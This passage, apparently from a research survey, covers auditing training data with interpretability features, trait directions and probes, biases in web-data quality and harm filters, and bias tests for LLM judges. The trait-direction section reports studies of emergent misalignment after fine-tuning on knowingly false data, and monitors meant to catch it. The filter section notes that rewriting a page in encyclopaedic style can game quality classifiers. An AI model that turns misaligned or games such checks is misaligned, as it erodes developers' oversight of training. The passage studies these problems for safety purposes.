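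The most convincing result came from real data, 10,000 examples used to fine-tune the open model Tulu-3. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts correlated with features for "hope" in the responses. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that had generated the data. They then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts that varied the suspected triggers. It had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a character in them, and sometimes used it for coding questions too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was built on the same base model, never used the phrase.

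An LLM asked to list correlations in the same data missed this one. The confirmation is also unusually reliable, because anyone can search for a fixed phrase without relying on a feature's label or an LLM judge.

### Missing features and misleading labels

A feature dictionary can fail because it has no feature for a property, or because a feature that responds reliably has the wrong label. Both failures depend on how the dictionary was made.

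Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained this sparse autoencoder on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) report in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that it covers a surprisingly broad range of concepts but captures only a fraction of the model's computation. It may lack features for things that matter in, say, parish registers but seldom come up in chat.

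Jiang and colleagues found some signs of this when they used features to search for documents with a given property. The features worked better on chat answers and similar material than on biology abstracts. For abstracts that reported a negative result, average precision, which measures how high the right documents rank, was 0.049 with features and 0.175 with ordinary embeddings and an expanded query. The search relied most on a feature labeled as acknowledging limitations and failures. That label is close to the query, but the feature may respond to something else in scientific text.

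Goodfire also deliberately removed "toxic features" from the released dictionary, according to its notes. McGrath and colleagues explain that most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and suggest that this removal may account for the gap. It probably accounts for part of the gap, which is 6.1%, but McGrath and colleagues put the removals at about 3.5%, including "dead" features that never respond. An auditor who used this dictionary to look for violent material in a training set would lack some of the relevant features because Goodfire had removed them. The dictionary still has features for offensive language, which occurred together with features for race, gender and religion in a set of web comments.

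Smaller dictionaries miss more concepts. Jiang and colleagues repeated the planted-correlation test with a dictionary of about 16,000 features for a small Gemma model. This dictionary recovered none of the planted pairs, and none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". A dictionary of about 65,000 features for the same model recovered some of the pairs, with much more noise.

Searching the labels cannot fully distinguish a missing feature from a poorly labeled one, since a feature for Croatian might be labeled "foreign-language text". To find out, an analyst has to run Croatian documents through the reader model and look for a feature that responds to most of them and to little else. If one exists, it needs a better label; otherwise, that dictionary cannot detect Croatian with a single feature.

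A planted test can reveal either failure, as long as the tester examines the responses as well as the labels. The scores of 0.75 and 0.80 measure only how well the labels match the truth. When the top feature for musicals turned out to be about developing "a creative scenario", the score of 0 did not show whether the dictionary lacked a feature for musicals or had one under another name.

In an ordinary audit, where nobody has planted anything, misleading labels are easier to catch than missing features. Jiang and colleagues had an LLM relabel the highest-ranking features using examples from the data being audited, then had an LLM judge check every document for the labelled property. One label changed from "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena" to a description of prose that personifies objects and settings. From the new label, they predicted that newer OpenAI models personify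 objects more when playing a role, and the judge's verdicts on answers to 185 new prompts matched this prediction. The judge can make errors too, and because the researchers used mainly one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for both labelling and checking, the same misunderstanding could affect both steps and go unnoticed. Checking labels can't reveal a missing feature, because the audit never proposes that property for the judge to look for.

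Another failure is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for "animals" might not respond to documents about dogs. Its label would be correct wherever it responds, but its frequency would understate how many documents are about animals. A test that planted only documents about cats would miss this, so a test needs several varieties of the planted property.

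### Trait directions as a screen for training data

If the auditor already knows which property to look for, a single direction in the activations may be enough. Unlike a linear probe, a trait direction needs no labelled examples, only a description of the trait. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, wrote five instructions that express a trait such as honesty and five that contradict it, and combined each with 30 questions. This gave 150 activation vectors for each side, with means h⁺ and h⁻. The trait direction is the difference between the means, scaled to length 1:

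d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The projection of any other activation vector h onto this direction, h · d, then serves as a reading of the trait.

The best-known work of this kind is *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned models on various datasets, measured how far each model's activations moved along a trait's direction, and used an LLM judge to score how strongly the trait appeared in the model's answers. The size of the shift correlated strongly with the judge's score. They also proposed running the training data through the model before fine-tuning and projecting the resulting activations onto the trait's direction, so that a developer could flag a suspicious dataset without first training on it.

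In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested that screen on data with no openly harmful content. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, at five levels of wrongness. They then asked it unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, meaning those that showed harmful or hostile tendencies. For mathematics, the share rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. In every domain, the projections of the training data onto dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose with the level of wrongness. Ranking these datasets by their projections would have been a good guide to their risk.

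For each of twelve recent news events, the researchers then built two datasets of model-written answers that asserted the same false outcome. For the first, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it. For the second, they gave a model a coherent story in which the outcome was true. The instructions did not appear in the training data. For eleven of the twelve events, training on the first dataset produced more misalignment than training on the second. Yet the two datasets had similar projections on all eight traits, and both had higher projections than matched true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness.

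The projections therefore measured falsehood. They predicted misalignment in the first experiment because falsehood and misalignment varied together there, and they failed once falsehood no longer varied. Still, they detected falsehood that content filters mostly missed. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical or financial advice.

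Trait names can mislead just as feature labels can. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared the answers of an ordinary chat model with those of a version fine-tuned on human text, running both sets of answers through the unmodified model. The fine-tuned version's answers lay 2.4 standard deviations further along the "impolite" direction, 2.1 along "apathetic" and 1.5 along "evil". Human advice may well be blunter than a chatbot's, but a developer who took the "evil" figure literally would reject much ordinary human writing. The paper treats its named directions as "operational readouts", not psychological assessments.

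Movement during fine-tuning is also hard to interpret because models trained towards different traits move partly in the same direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained 24 versions of a model, each towards a different trait, and found that about half the length of each version's shift lay along a shared axis. Even versions trained towards opposite traits moved partly in the same direction. Nghiem and colleagues saw a similar effect in models during training. Two fine-tuned Llama models had moved equally far along the main axis, but one gave 4% misaligned answers and the other 29%. A monitor that used all seven of their trait readings could tell such cases apart. Over 468 saved versions of models trained on new datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Nghiem and colleagues warn that it may need recalibration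 for a different model or training method.

The standard procedure can also fail to extract a trait direction from a model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports several such failures, though some of the missing directions could be transferred from a related fine-tuned version. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a screen measures only the traits someone chose in advance.

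### How many documents a null result needs

An audit may find nothing because it examined too few relevant documents. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) work out how many such documents a linear probe needs. They studied probes that use a model's activations to predict which of two groups a text is about, such as men or women. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random text about one group higher than a random text about the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

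Standard tests use sentences that all contain a word revealing the attribute being tested, such as "man" or "woman". The probes reached an AUC of 1.000 on these sentences for all six models and all four attributes tested. When only 30% of the sentences contained such a word, the AUC for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

The drop follows from a short argument. Let α be the share of texts with a telling word, and suppose the probe separates those texts perfectly. Pick one text about each group. If at least one of the two is marked, the probe ranks them correctly. If neither is, which happens with probability (1 − α)², it can only guess. So the best possible AUC is

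AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

which is 0.755 for α = 0.3. A more complex classifier cannot beat this limit, because the unmarked texts contain nothing for it to find.

Suppose an analyst audits 300 job references, half about men and half about women, and only 2% contain a word that reveals the gender. The best possible AUC is 1 − 0.98²/2, or about 0.520. With 300 texts, chance alone gives the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.033, so a test at the usual 5% level requires an AUC of at least 0.555. A perfect probe would reach that threshold in only about 15% of audits. In the rest, the analyst would find no significant signal, even though the model represents gender perfectly well.

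To have an 80% chance of detecting the signal, the analyst needs roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / (3 × 0.0198²) ≈ 5,260

texts, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for the 5% level and 80% power, and 0.0198 is the amount by which the best AUC exceeds 0.5. The same formula gives the other rows below.

| Share of marked texts | Best possible AUC | Held-out texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | about 30 |
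| 10% | 0.595 | about 230 |
| 5% | 0.549 | about 870 |
| 2% | 0.520 | about 5,260 |

These are minimum figures. They exclude the texts needed to train the probe, and real probes learn imperfectly. In Hai and Li's simulations, the share of marked texts had to be 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold before a trained probe detected the signal half the time. If the analyst cross-validates instead of setting aside a separate test sample, the required number nearly doubles.

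Marked texts can also be hard to count. A probe trained only on sentences with gendered words also scored sentences that merely named a profession, and its scores followed the profession's gender stereotype (AUC 0.69 to 0.87). In natural text, this can make a signal easier to detect than the formula suggests, but the probe may then be detecting occupation rather than gender.

Feature counts need a similar calculation. If one document in a thousand contains a trigger phrase, a random sample of 1,000 documents will contain no examples of it 37% of the time, however good the dictionary is.

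### Cost, breadth and repeatability

One argument for using internal features is that they require fewer tokens. To find what distinguished one chatbot from nine others, Jiang and colleagues used 3.5 million tokens with features and 25 to 28 million with two methods that relied on an LLM alone. In simpler comparisons, features used closer to half as many tokens as the LLM methods. The gap grows with the number of comparisons because the analyst can reuse a document's features, whereas the LLM has to process the answers again. These totals cover only the search for differences. Checking each proposed difference with a judge takes additional tokens under any of the methods.

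Unlike a probe or a trait direction, features also cover properties that nobody thought to ask about. This advantage may matter little when a difference is large. Features showed that Grok-4 ended its answers with an offer of further help more often than the model with the next-highest rate, by 46.3 percentage points, and one of the LLM methods found a gap of 46.1 points. The advantage is clearer for rare combinations like those in the planted texts and the Tulu-3 data.

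With a fixed reader and dictionary, the same documents should give the same feature readings in any order. The LLM baseline could not provide this consistency. But errors also repeat, so a second run with the same dictionary gives no new evidence about a missing feature. A newly trained dictionary would be a better check, but it may not contain the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that similar performance does not guarantee reproducible features. Two audits could therefore disagree because their dictionaries divide up the same activations differently.

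When the property is known and labelled examples exist, a plain probe is often the better choice. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier comparisons in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar data, and gave no consistent advantage when added to an analyst's other tools. Features are most useful for suggesting a regularity that the analyst can then confirm by other means, as with Tulu-3's stock phrase. They are much weaker evidence that a dataset lacks a property, unless the analyst has planted that property in similar documents, at a realistic rate, and recovered it.

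## Studies of what data filters keep and remove

Developers of language models collect far more web text than they want to train on, and many use a small model to score the pages and discard those that score low. If a nuisance property such as dialect or length lowers the score, text with that property becomes scarcer in the training data, even if nobody looks at the scores.

### Three ways to score a page

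A perplexity filter compares pages with a reference corpus. CCNet, a 2019 pipeline, used a simple language model trained on Wikipedia and kept the pages the model predicted well. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) lists several public training sets built this way.

Other developers choose a collection of texts they consider good and train a small classifier to tell these texts apart from random web pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The classifier's score estimates how likely a page is to come from the chosen collection.

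Since 2024, many pipelines have used a large model's ratings instead. The large model grades a sample of pages by a written rubric, and a small classifier learns to reproduce the grades, which is called distillation. Grading every page with the large model would cost too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling one already heavily filtered dataset would cost about $46 million at the price of Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models.

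The older methods equate quality with resemblance to a chosen collection. Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that such filters, when trained on Wikipedia and similar web text, tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). They also found that filters disproportionately classify non-standard varieties of a language as low-quality, according to *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026). A rubric at least states the property the developer wants, but the large model still has to interpret it.

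### How FineWeb-Edu was made

The best-documented example of distilled ratings is FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues at the company Hugging Face released in 2024. They started from FineWeb, a cleaned web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and proceeded as follows:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 random pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt asked it to add a point for each criterion a page met, and to think of grade-school and middle-school teaching so that it would not favour highly technical pages.
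2. The team fitted a linear regression that predicts the rating from a page's embedding. They used 410,000 of the ratings for this and kept 50,000 for validation.
3. They ran the regression on all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and rounded each score to a whole number.
4. They kept the pages that scored 3 or more. About 1.3 trillion tokens remained, or roughly 9%.

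On the validation pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%, counting a page as correct to select if Llama 3 had scored it 3 or higher. F1 combines the share of selected pages that are correct with the share of correct pages that the classifier selects. The score therefore measures how well the small classifier reproduces the much larger Llama 3's selection.

Newer pipelines vary this recipe. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B rate 500,000 German pages and trained separate small models for coherence, information value and educational quality. *propella-1* (2026) replaces the single score with 18 properties, on the grounds that one number mixes up several kinds of quality, so a developer can see which property excluded a page. However, it checked those annotations against a commercial language model's.

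Some teams check models' labels against human ones. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) accepted a batch of labels from the model DeepSeek-R1 only if more than 95% matched manual annotations. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) chose its labelling model by testing candidates on 100 texts, 50 of which the researchers had labelled by hand. The other 50 were translations from FineWeb-Edu, with the scores of FineWeb-Edu's small classifier as the reference, so the test partly measured agreement with an earlier pipeline's output.

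### Errors along a chain of labels

Suppose that 20% of pages are educational by human judgment. A large model agrees with people at a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and a small classifier agrees with the large model at the same rates. If their errors are independent, the small classifier is right about a page when both models are right or when its own error cancels the large model's:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

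Its sensitivity and specificity against people are therefore both 0.82, and the share of pages it marks as educational is

0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 30.8%

| Who labels the pages | Sensitivity and specificity against people | Share marked educational | Share of marked pages that are educational |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Large model | 0.9 | 26% | 69% |
| Small classifier | 0.82 | 30.8% | 53% |

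The validation report for the small classifier would still show 90%, because it covers only the last link in the chain. In a traceability chain, the stated uncertainty would have to include both links.

How often people and the small classifier agree with each other depends on how much their disagreements with the large model overlap. If each disagrees with the large model on 10% of pages, they can agree with each other on anywhere from 80% to 100% of pages, so treating the disagreements as independent is only a convenient assumption. When the large model's mistakes are scattered, a simple classifier trained on its labels may be unable to reproduce them, and so may end up closer to people than the large model is. But the classifier can easily learn and repeat a consistent mistake, such as overrating pages with a formal tone.

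*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which filters training data to keep a model from learning a chosen subject, found that even randomly flipped labels made filtering substantially worse. It describes the combined error with the same formula as above. Classifiers that score single tokens still generalised well from low-quality labels, but classifiers that score whole documents did not.

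*MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish pipeline that uses a chain of three models. A language model scored about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5. A mid-sized model, a Turkish version of BERT, was trained on these scores and matched them exactly in 70.7% of cases and within one step in 93.9%. BERT was too slow for the whole corpus, so the developers trained a much simpler classifier on about 480,000 of its decisions to keep or discard a page. This classifier agreed with BERT on 94.4% of new pages at about ninety times the speed, which the paper describes as "no loss of accuracy". But the 94.4% measures only the classifier's agreement with BERT, and leaves out BERT's disagreements with the language model and the language model's with people. The agreement rates from the two steps can't simply be multiplied, since the first concerns six grades and the second a yes-or-no decision.

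Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, compared ratings of the kind behind FineWeb-Edu with people's ratings. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages with FineWeb-Edu's rubric, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. That is a large gap when the threshold for keeping a page is 3, but the sample was far from typical. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier score changed most when a model rewrote them, so the result shows that Llama can overrate pages, but not by how much it overrates an ordinary one.

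### Rewriting a page without changing its facts

Those rewritten pages came from a larger experiment designed to change the style of pages while keeping their content fixed. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two others that Nvidia released.

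| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, Wikipedia style | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |

Depending on the classifier, around 5 to 7% of the rewritten pages passed the threshold of 3 although the originals had scored 2 or less. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the mean score rose in all 26 subject areas examined. A customer's review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it scored 0.52. Rewritten as an encyclopaedia entry about "a notable cup of tea", it scored 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would put it in FineWeb-Edu.

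Part of the increase may be justified, because the rubric awards points for coherence and a clear, consistent writing style, and a rewrite can improve both. The rewriting model also sometimes broke its instructions. In one published example, it added a closing sentence recommending the page to educators, which might raise an educational score. The tea review's score is still clearly wrong, since the review isn't useful for teaching children under any reading of the rubric. A website owner could exploit this weakness to get material into training sets.

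### What a classifier learns from its reference texts

A classifier trained on designated good texts has no rubric, and it is natural to assume that it finds pages resembling those texts. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. If the classifier is as good as it can be, its score for a page x is

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

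where p_good is the probability of such a page in the reference set and p_web its probability in the raw web data. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. Say that one kind of page makes up 4% of the reference set and 4% of the web, and another kind makes up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. The pages of the first kind score 0.5 and those of the second 0.99, although the first kind is four times as common among the good texts. The classifier rewards being unlike the web as much as being like the reference.

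The researchers filtered a large web corpus with several reference sets, at several levels of strictness, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on each selection. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. But for most reference sets, it improved the models' predictions of the reference texts only up to a point. With two of the sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

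Nait Saada and colleagues found the explanation by splitting KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, the models predicted the top-scoring part better and the bottom part much worse. The top part was also closest to ARC-Easy in embedding space. The filter had in effect removed most of the web pages and the reference texts that resembled them, which happened to suit ARC-Easy. The researchers conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text.

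A ratio of probabilities reflects any difference between the reference data and the web data, relevant or not. OpenOrca, a collection of model-written answers, contains shorter texts than the web corpus, and the classifier trained on it gave short texts higher scores. Adjusting the lengths in OpenOrca did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also chose raw web pages of matching length for training. The bias did not appear with KnowledgePile as the reference, so it comes more from the pairing of reference and web data than from the method.

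They also tested whether the score ranks text by quality. If cleaner text makes learning easier, a model trained on it should sometimes predict dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text itself. This happened when the researchers made text "dirty" by shuffling its tokens, but it did not happen consistently along the classifier's scale. Models trained on pages with middling scores were often the best at predicting both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pages. The researchers think the score mainly reflects similarity in style and subject.

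### African American Language under sixteen filters

The largest audit of dialect, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), compared how filters score African American Language and White Mainstream English. African American Language is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, which many African Americans use. White Mainstream English is the paper's term for the variety associated with White Americans and common on Wikipedia. Deas and colleagues drew equal numbers of texts in each from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web corpus, and scored them with 16 filters of all the types described above, plus filters for language and toxicity. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average.

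Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that use Wikipedia as their example of good text. Other filters with Wikipedia among their references had the opposite bias, so the choice of reference alone does not determine the direction of the bias.

The researchers used another classifier, built on Twitter posts, to find the texts and kept those it gave a probability of at least 0.8. They had three native speakers check a sample of its choices in a different corpus, C4. The speakers found features of African American Language in 31% of the texts with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, but only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rap artists. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, much of the "dialect" sample was keyword spam that a quality filter ought to reject. The two samples also differed in average length, 510 against 785, and length alone can affect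 a score.

The audit's second experiment avoids the spam by using text from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above song lyrics and tweets. The experiment had no mainstream English from the same sources for comparison, so these results compare genres. Isolating the effect of dialect would require the same content written in both varieties, like the paired versions in the Wikipedia experiment.

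The same paper gives stronger evidence by comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, which is a selection from it. The dialect classifier marked about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth as much. Spam accounts for some of the drop, and so does subject matter, since people seldom write lessons for schoolchildren in this variety. Whatever the reasons, a model trained only on FineWeb-Edu is trained on almost no African American Language.

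### Whom harm filters remove

Filters for harmful content differ in what they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each. They used software to find the names of people on these pages and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people taken from Wikidata. This let them count which groups lost the most mentions.

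| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for the C4 corpus | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

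"Postcolonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically remove women more than men. The difference is clear for the word list and the Dolma classifier but negligible for Perspective. Some of the gap reflects what the pages were about rather than filter error, since the occupation removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. A developer who wants to exclude pornography might accept that. Removing singers or politicians who appear beside a listed word is harder to justify, and the counts do not separate these two kinds of removal.

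The filters often flagged different text. A second toxicity classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged as harmful. No person labelled the sentences, so we can't tell which classifier was right, and the two may measure different kinds of harm. The two word lists also differ in this way. One mostly matches sexual terms, and the other mostly matches terms such as "slave" and "blacks", which often appear in harmless writing about history.

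Quality filters could not replace harm filters, because they kept flagged sentences more often than others. The quality filter trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of those that a harm filter had flagged. The one trained on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences may have survived more often because news and history describe violence and prejudice in well-edited prose.

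### When a biased score still selects well

Developers can fairly reply that they never set out to measure quality in the abstract. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) explicitly uses "quality" to mean a page's predicted usefulness in training, which is itself a proxy for benchmark results. By that standard, filters often work. Penedo and colleagues trained two identical models on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from the filtered version, FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and on the science questions of ARC from 46% to 57%.

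Filtering also improves benchmark scores in languages other than English. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained one classifier on good texts in many languages and used it to select data for models with a billion parameters. Average benchmark accuracy rose from 40.2% without filtering to 42.4% in Chinese, and from 36.4% to 38.6% in Spanish. French text selected by a classifier trained only on Nordic languages led to slightly better results than text selected by a French classifier. The researchers can't say whether the Nordic classifier had learned something about content or just recognised formatting, such as Wikipedia's markup, that looks alike in every language.

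The chain example shows why a classifier that measures poorly can still be useful for selecting pages. The small classifier overstated the share of educational pages by more than half, but 53% of the pages it marked as educational actually were, compared with 20% of pages in the raw data. A developer who has more pages than needed loses little by discarding some good ones.

Keeping a fixed share of pages also requires only that the filter rank them correctly. If a filter scores every page half a point too low, a developer who keeps the top 10% gets the same pages as before, while one who keeps everything above 3 gets fewer. An error that differs between groups can change the ranking itself. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found no sign of a bias towards English in classifiers derived from English ones, but their scores shifted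 in languages missing from their training. Developers could correct a uniform shift with a separate cut-off for each language, because software can identify the language of most pages. This is harder to do for a dialect, because the available classifier recognises one so poorly.

Benchmarks are a weak check on that kind of loss. Suppose a filter keeps 82% of good pages in mainstream English but only 41% of those in a dialect that accounts for 1% of all good pages. The dialect's share of the remaining good pages falls by half, to about 0.5%. The other 99.5% are still good, so a model's average score on science questions will hardly change. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a developer's routine tests would not reveal the problem.

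The benchmarks may also favor the same kind of text as the filter. FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives high scores to material suited to schools, and its largest reported gain was on school science. The selection contains more about education and history than FineWeb does, and less about business, entertainment and travel. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise, because a different one worked better for benchmarks such as HellaSwag, which tests everyday situations. Strict filtering also discards useful data. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Nemotron-CC* that FineWeb-Edu and a similar dataset removed about 90% of the data, too much for very long training runs, and they combined several classifiers to recover more. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) found that for *FineVision*, a collection of image and text data, keeping a broad range of examples worked better than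 filtering strictly by a judge model's ratings.

### Whether filtering feeds on itself

A model that rates pages has usually learned from filtered pages, and its ratings help choose the text for the next model, so a bias could grow with every round. For example, if a model underrates a dialect, the filter might remove much of it, and the next model would then learn less of it and underrate it more.

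Penedo and colleagues report that Llama 3, which supplied the ratings for FineWeb-Edu, was itself trained on data selected with classifiers that had learned from model-written labels. When they compared how well their two models predicted text from various sources, the one trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on Wikipedia and academic papers, and generally worse on Reddit and on tweets in African American Language. In *MiniCPM4* (2025), the examples of good text used to train the filter included pages that a language model had rated above 4 and textbook-style passages that a language model had written.

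These studies don't show that a model that predicts a dialect badly also rates it lower. The link is plausible, but a rating also depends on the rubric and on later tuning, and none of the studies compares the ratings of models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. The claim that the bias grows over many rounds is also an inference, and repeated filtering alone would not make it grow. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of mainstream pages and 5% of dialect pages, which roughly halves the dialect's share. If the next team applies an equally biased filter to a fresh crawl of the web, the dialect's share is again about half of what it was on the web, not a quarter. It shrinks further only if the new filter is more biased than the old one, if the team filters an already filtered corpus, or if the web itself has changed.

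Nait Saada and colleagues ran a filter twice. They selected the top 20% of web pages with OpenOrca as the reference, used that selection as the reference for a second classifier, and trained a model on the second classifier's top 1%. This model reached 53.8% benchmark accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the first selection. The second selection was also much stricter, so the gain may come from strictness rather than repetition. The researchers did not have a newly trained language model rate text between the two rounds, and they did not measure which kinds of writing had disappeared. To test how filtered training data affects later ratings, one could keep the crawl and the rubric fixed, train one rater on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, and have both score the same passages in two dialects.

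## Controlled tests of LLM judges: identical answers, swapped order and changed style

FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned to copy ratings from an LLM judge. To test such a judge without a reference value for quality, researchers construct pairs of answers with a known correct verdict and ask the judge which answer is better.

| Pair shown to the judge | Verdict of an unbiased judge | What another verdict indicates |
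|---|---|---|
| The same text twice | Tie | A preference with no content behind it |
| Two answers, then the same two in reverse order | The same in both orders | A preference for a position |
| One content in two styles or lengths | Tie | An effect of a nuisance property |
| One answer known to be better | The better answer | Low sensitivity to the measurand |

A judge that always answered "tie" would pass every test except the one with a known better answer.

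### Identical answers

A light sensor produces a small current, called dark current, even in complete darkness. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) use the term for any verdict other than a tie when a judge compares two identical answers. They tested whole configurations, including the prompt template and parser, because changing either can matter as much as changing the model. They did not score one model, Devstral Small 2, because it wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting marks that the parser rejected.

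The tests also separate blank inputs from ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling the results gives a dark current (the rate of picking a winner when there is nothing to choose between) of 67%, which makes the model look unusable even though it made no errors on text. Blank inputs test how a pipeline handles missing answers, which many pipelines can reject before calling a model. The 80 calls also repeated just two prompts, so they are weak evidence even about blank inputs.

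Passing the test with identical text proves little, because a model can easily notice that two texts are the same. Usami and colleagues also wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same items on a checklist in different words. The same Llama model picked a winner in every pair, in both orders. Some of its choices might reflect real differences in quality, since the answers were matched only on the checklist.

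Computer programs allow a stricter version of this test. For each of 96 small programming tasks, Usami and colleagues wrote two correct programs that looked different, and confirmed by running them that they gave the same output on every allowed input. Three newer judges called all 96 pairs ties in both orders, and reliably preferred a correct program to a faulty one. The tasks came from only eight simple templates, so this is a favourable case for the judges.

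### Swapped order

Showing each pair in both orders reveals why a judge picks a winner between equally good answers. The same answer may win twice, which indicates a preference for something in its content or wording. The same position may win twice. Or the judge may pick a winner in one order and call a tie in the other, which counts half because only one of the two verdicts is a false preference:

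false preference rate = content + position + ½ × one-sided

For the 60 checklist pairs, Usami and colleagues obtained the following counts.

| Judge | False preference rate | Content | Position | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 27 | 32 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 0 | 5 | 21 |

The two smaller models, Llama and Qwen2.5-14B, have almost the same rate of false preferences. Asking in both orders and cancelling contradictory verdicts would remove nearly all of Llama's, but only about half of Qwen2.5-14B's.

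Position bias was the first well-known bias of LLM judges, and it used to be much larger. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the same tests on older and newer models. A judge may change its verdict even when it gets the same prompt twice, so they took the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped and subtracted the share that changed when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older models. It was at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

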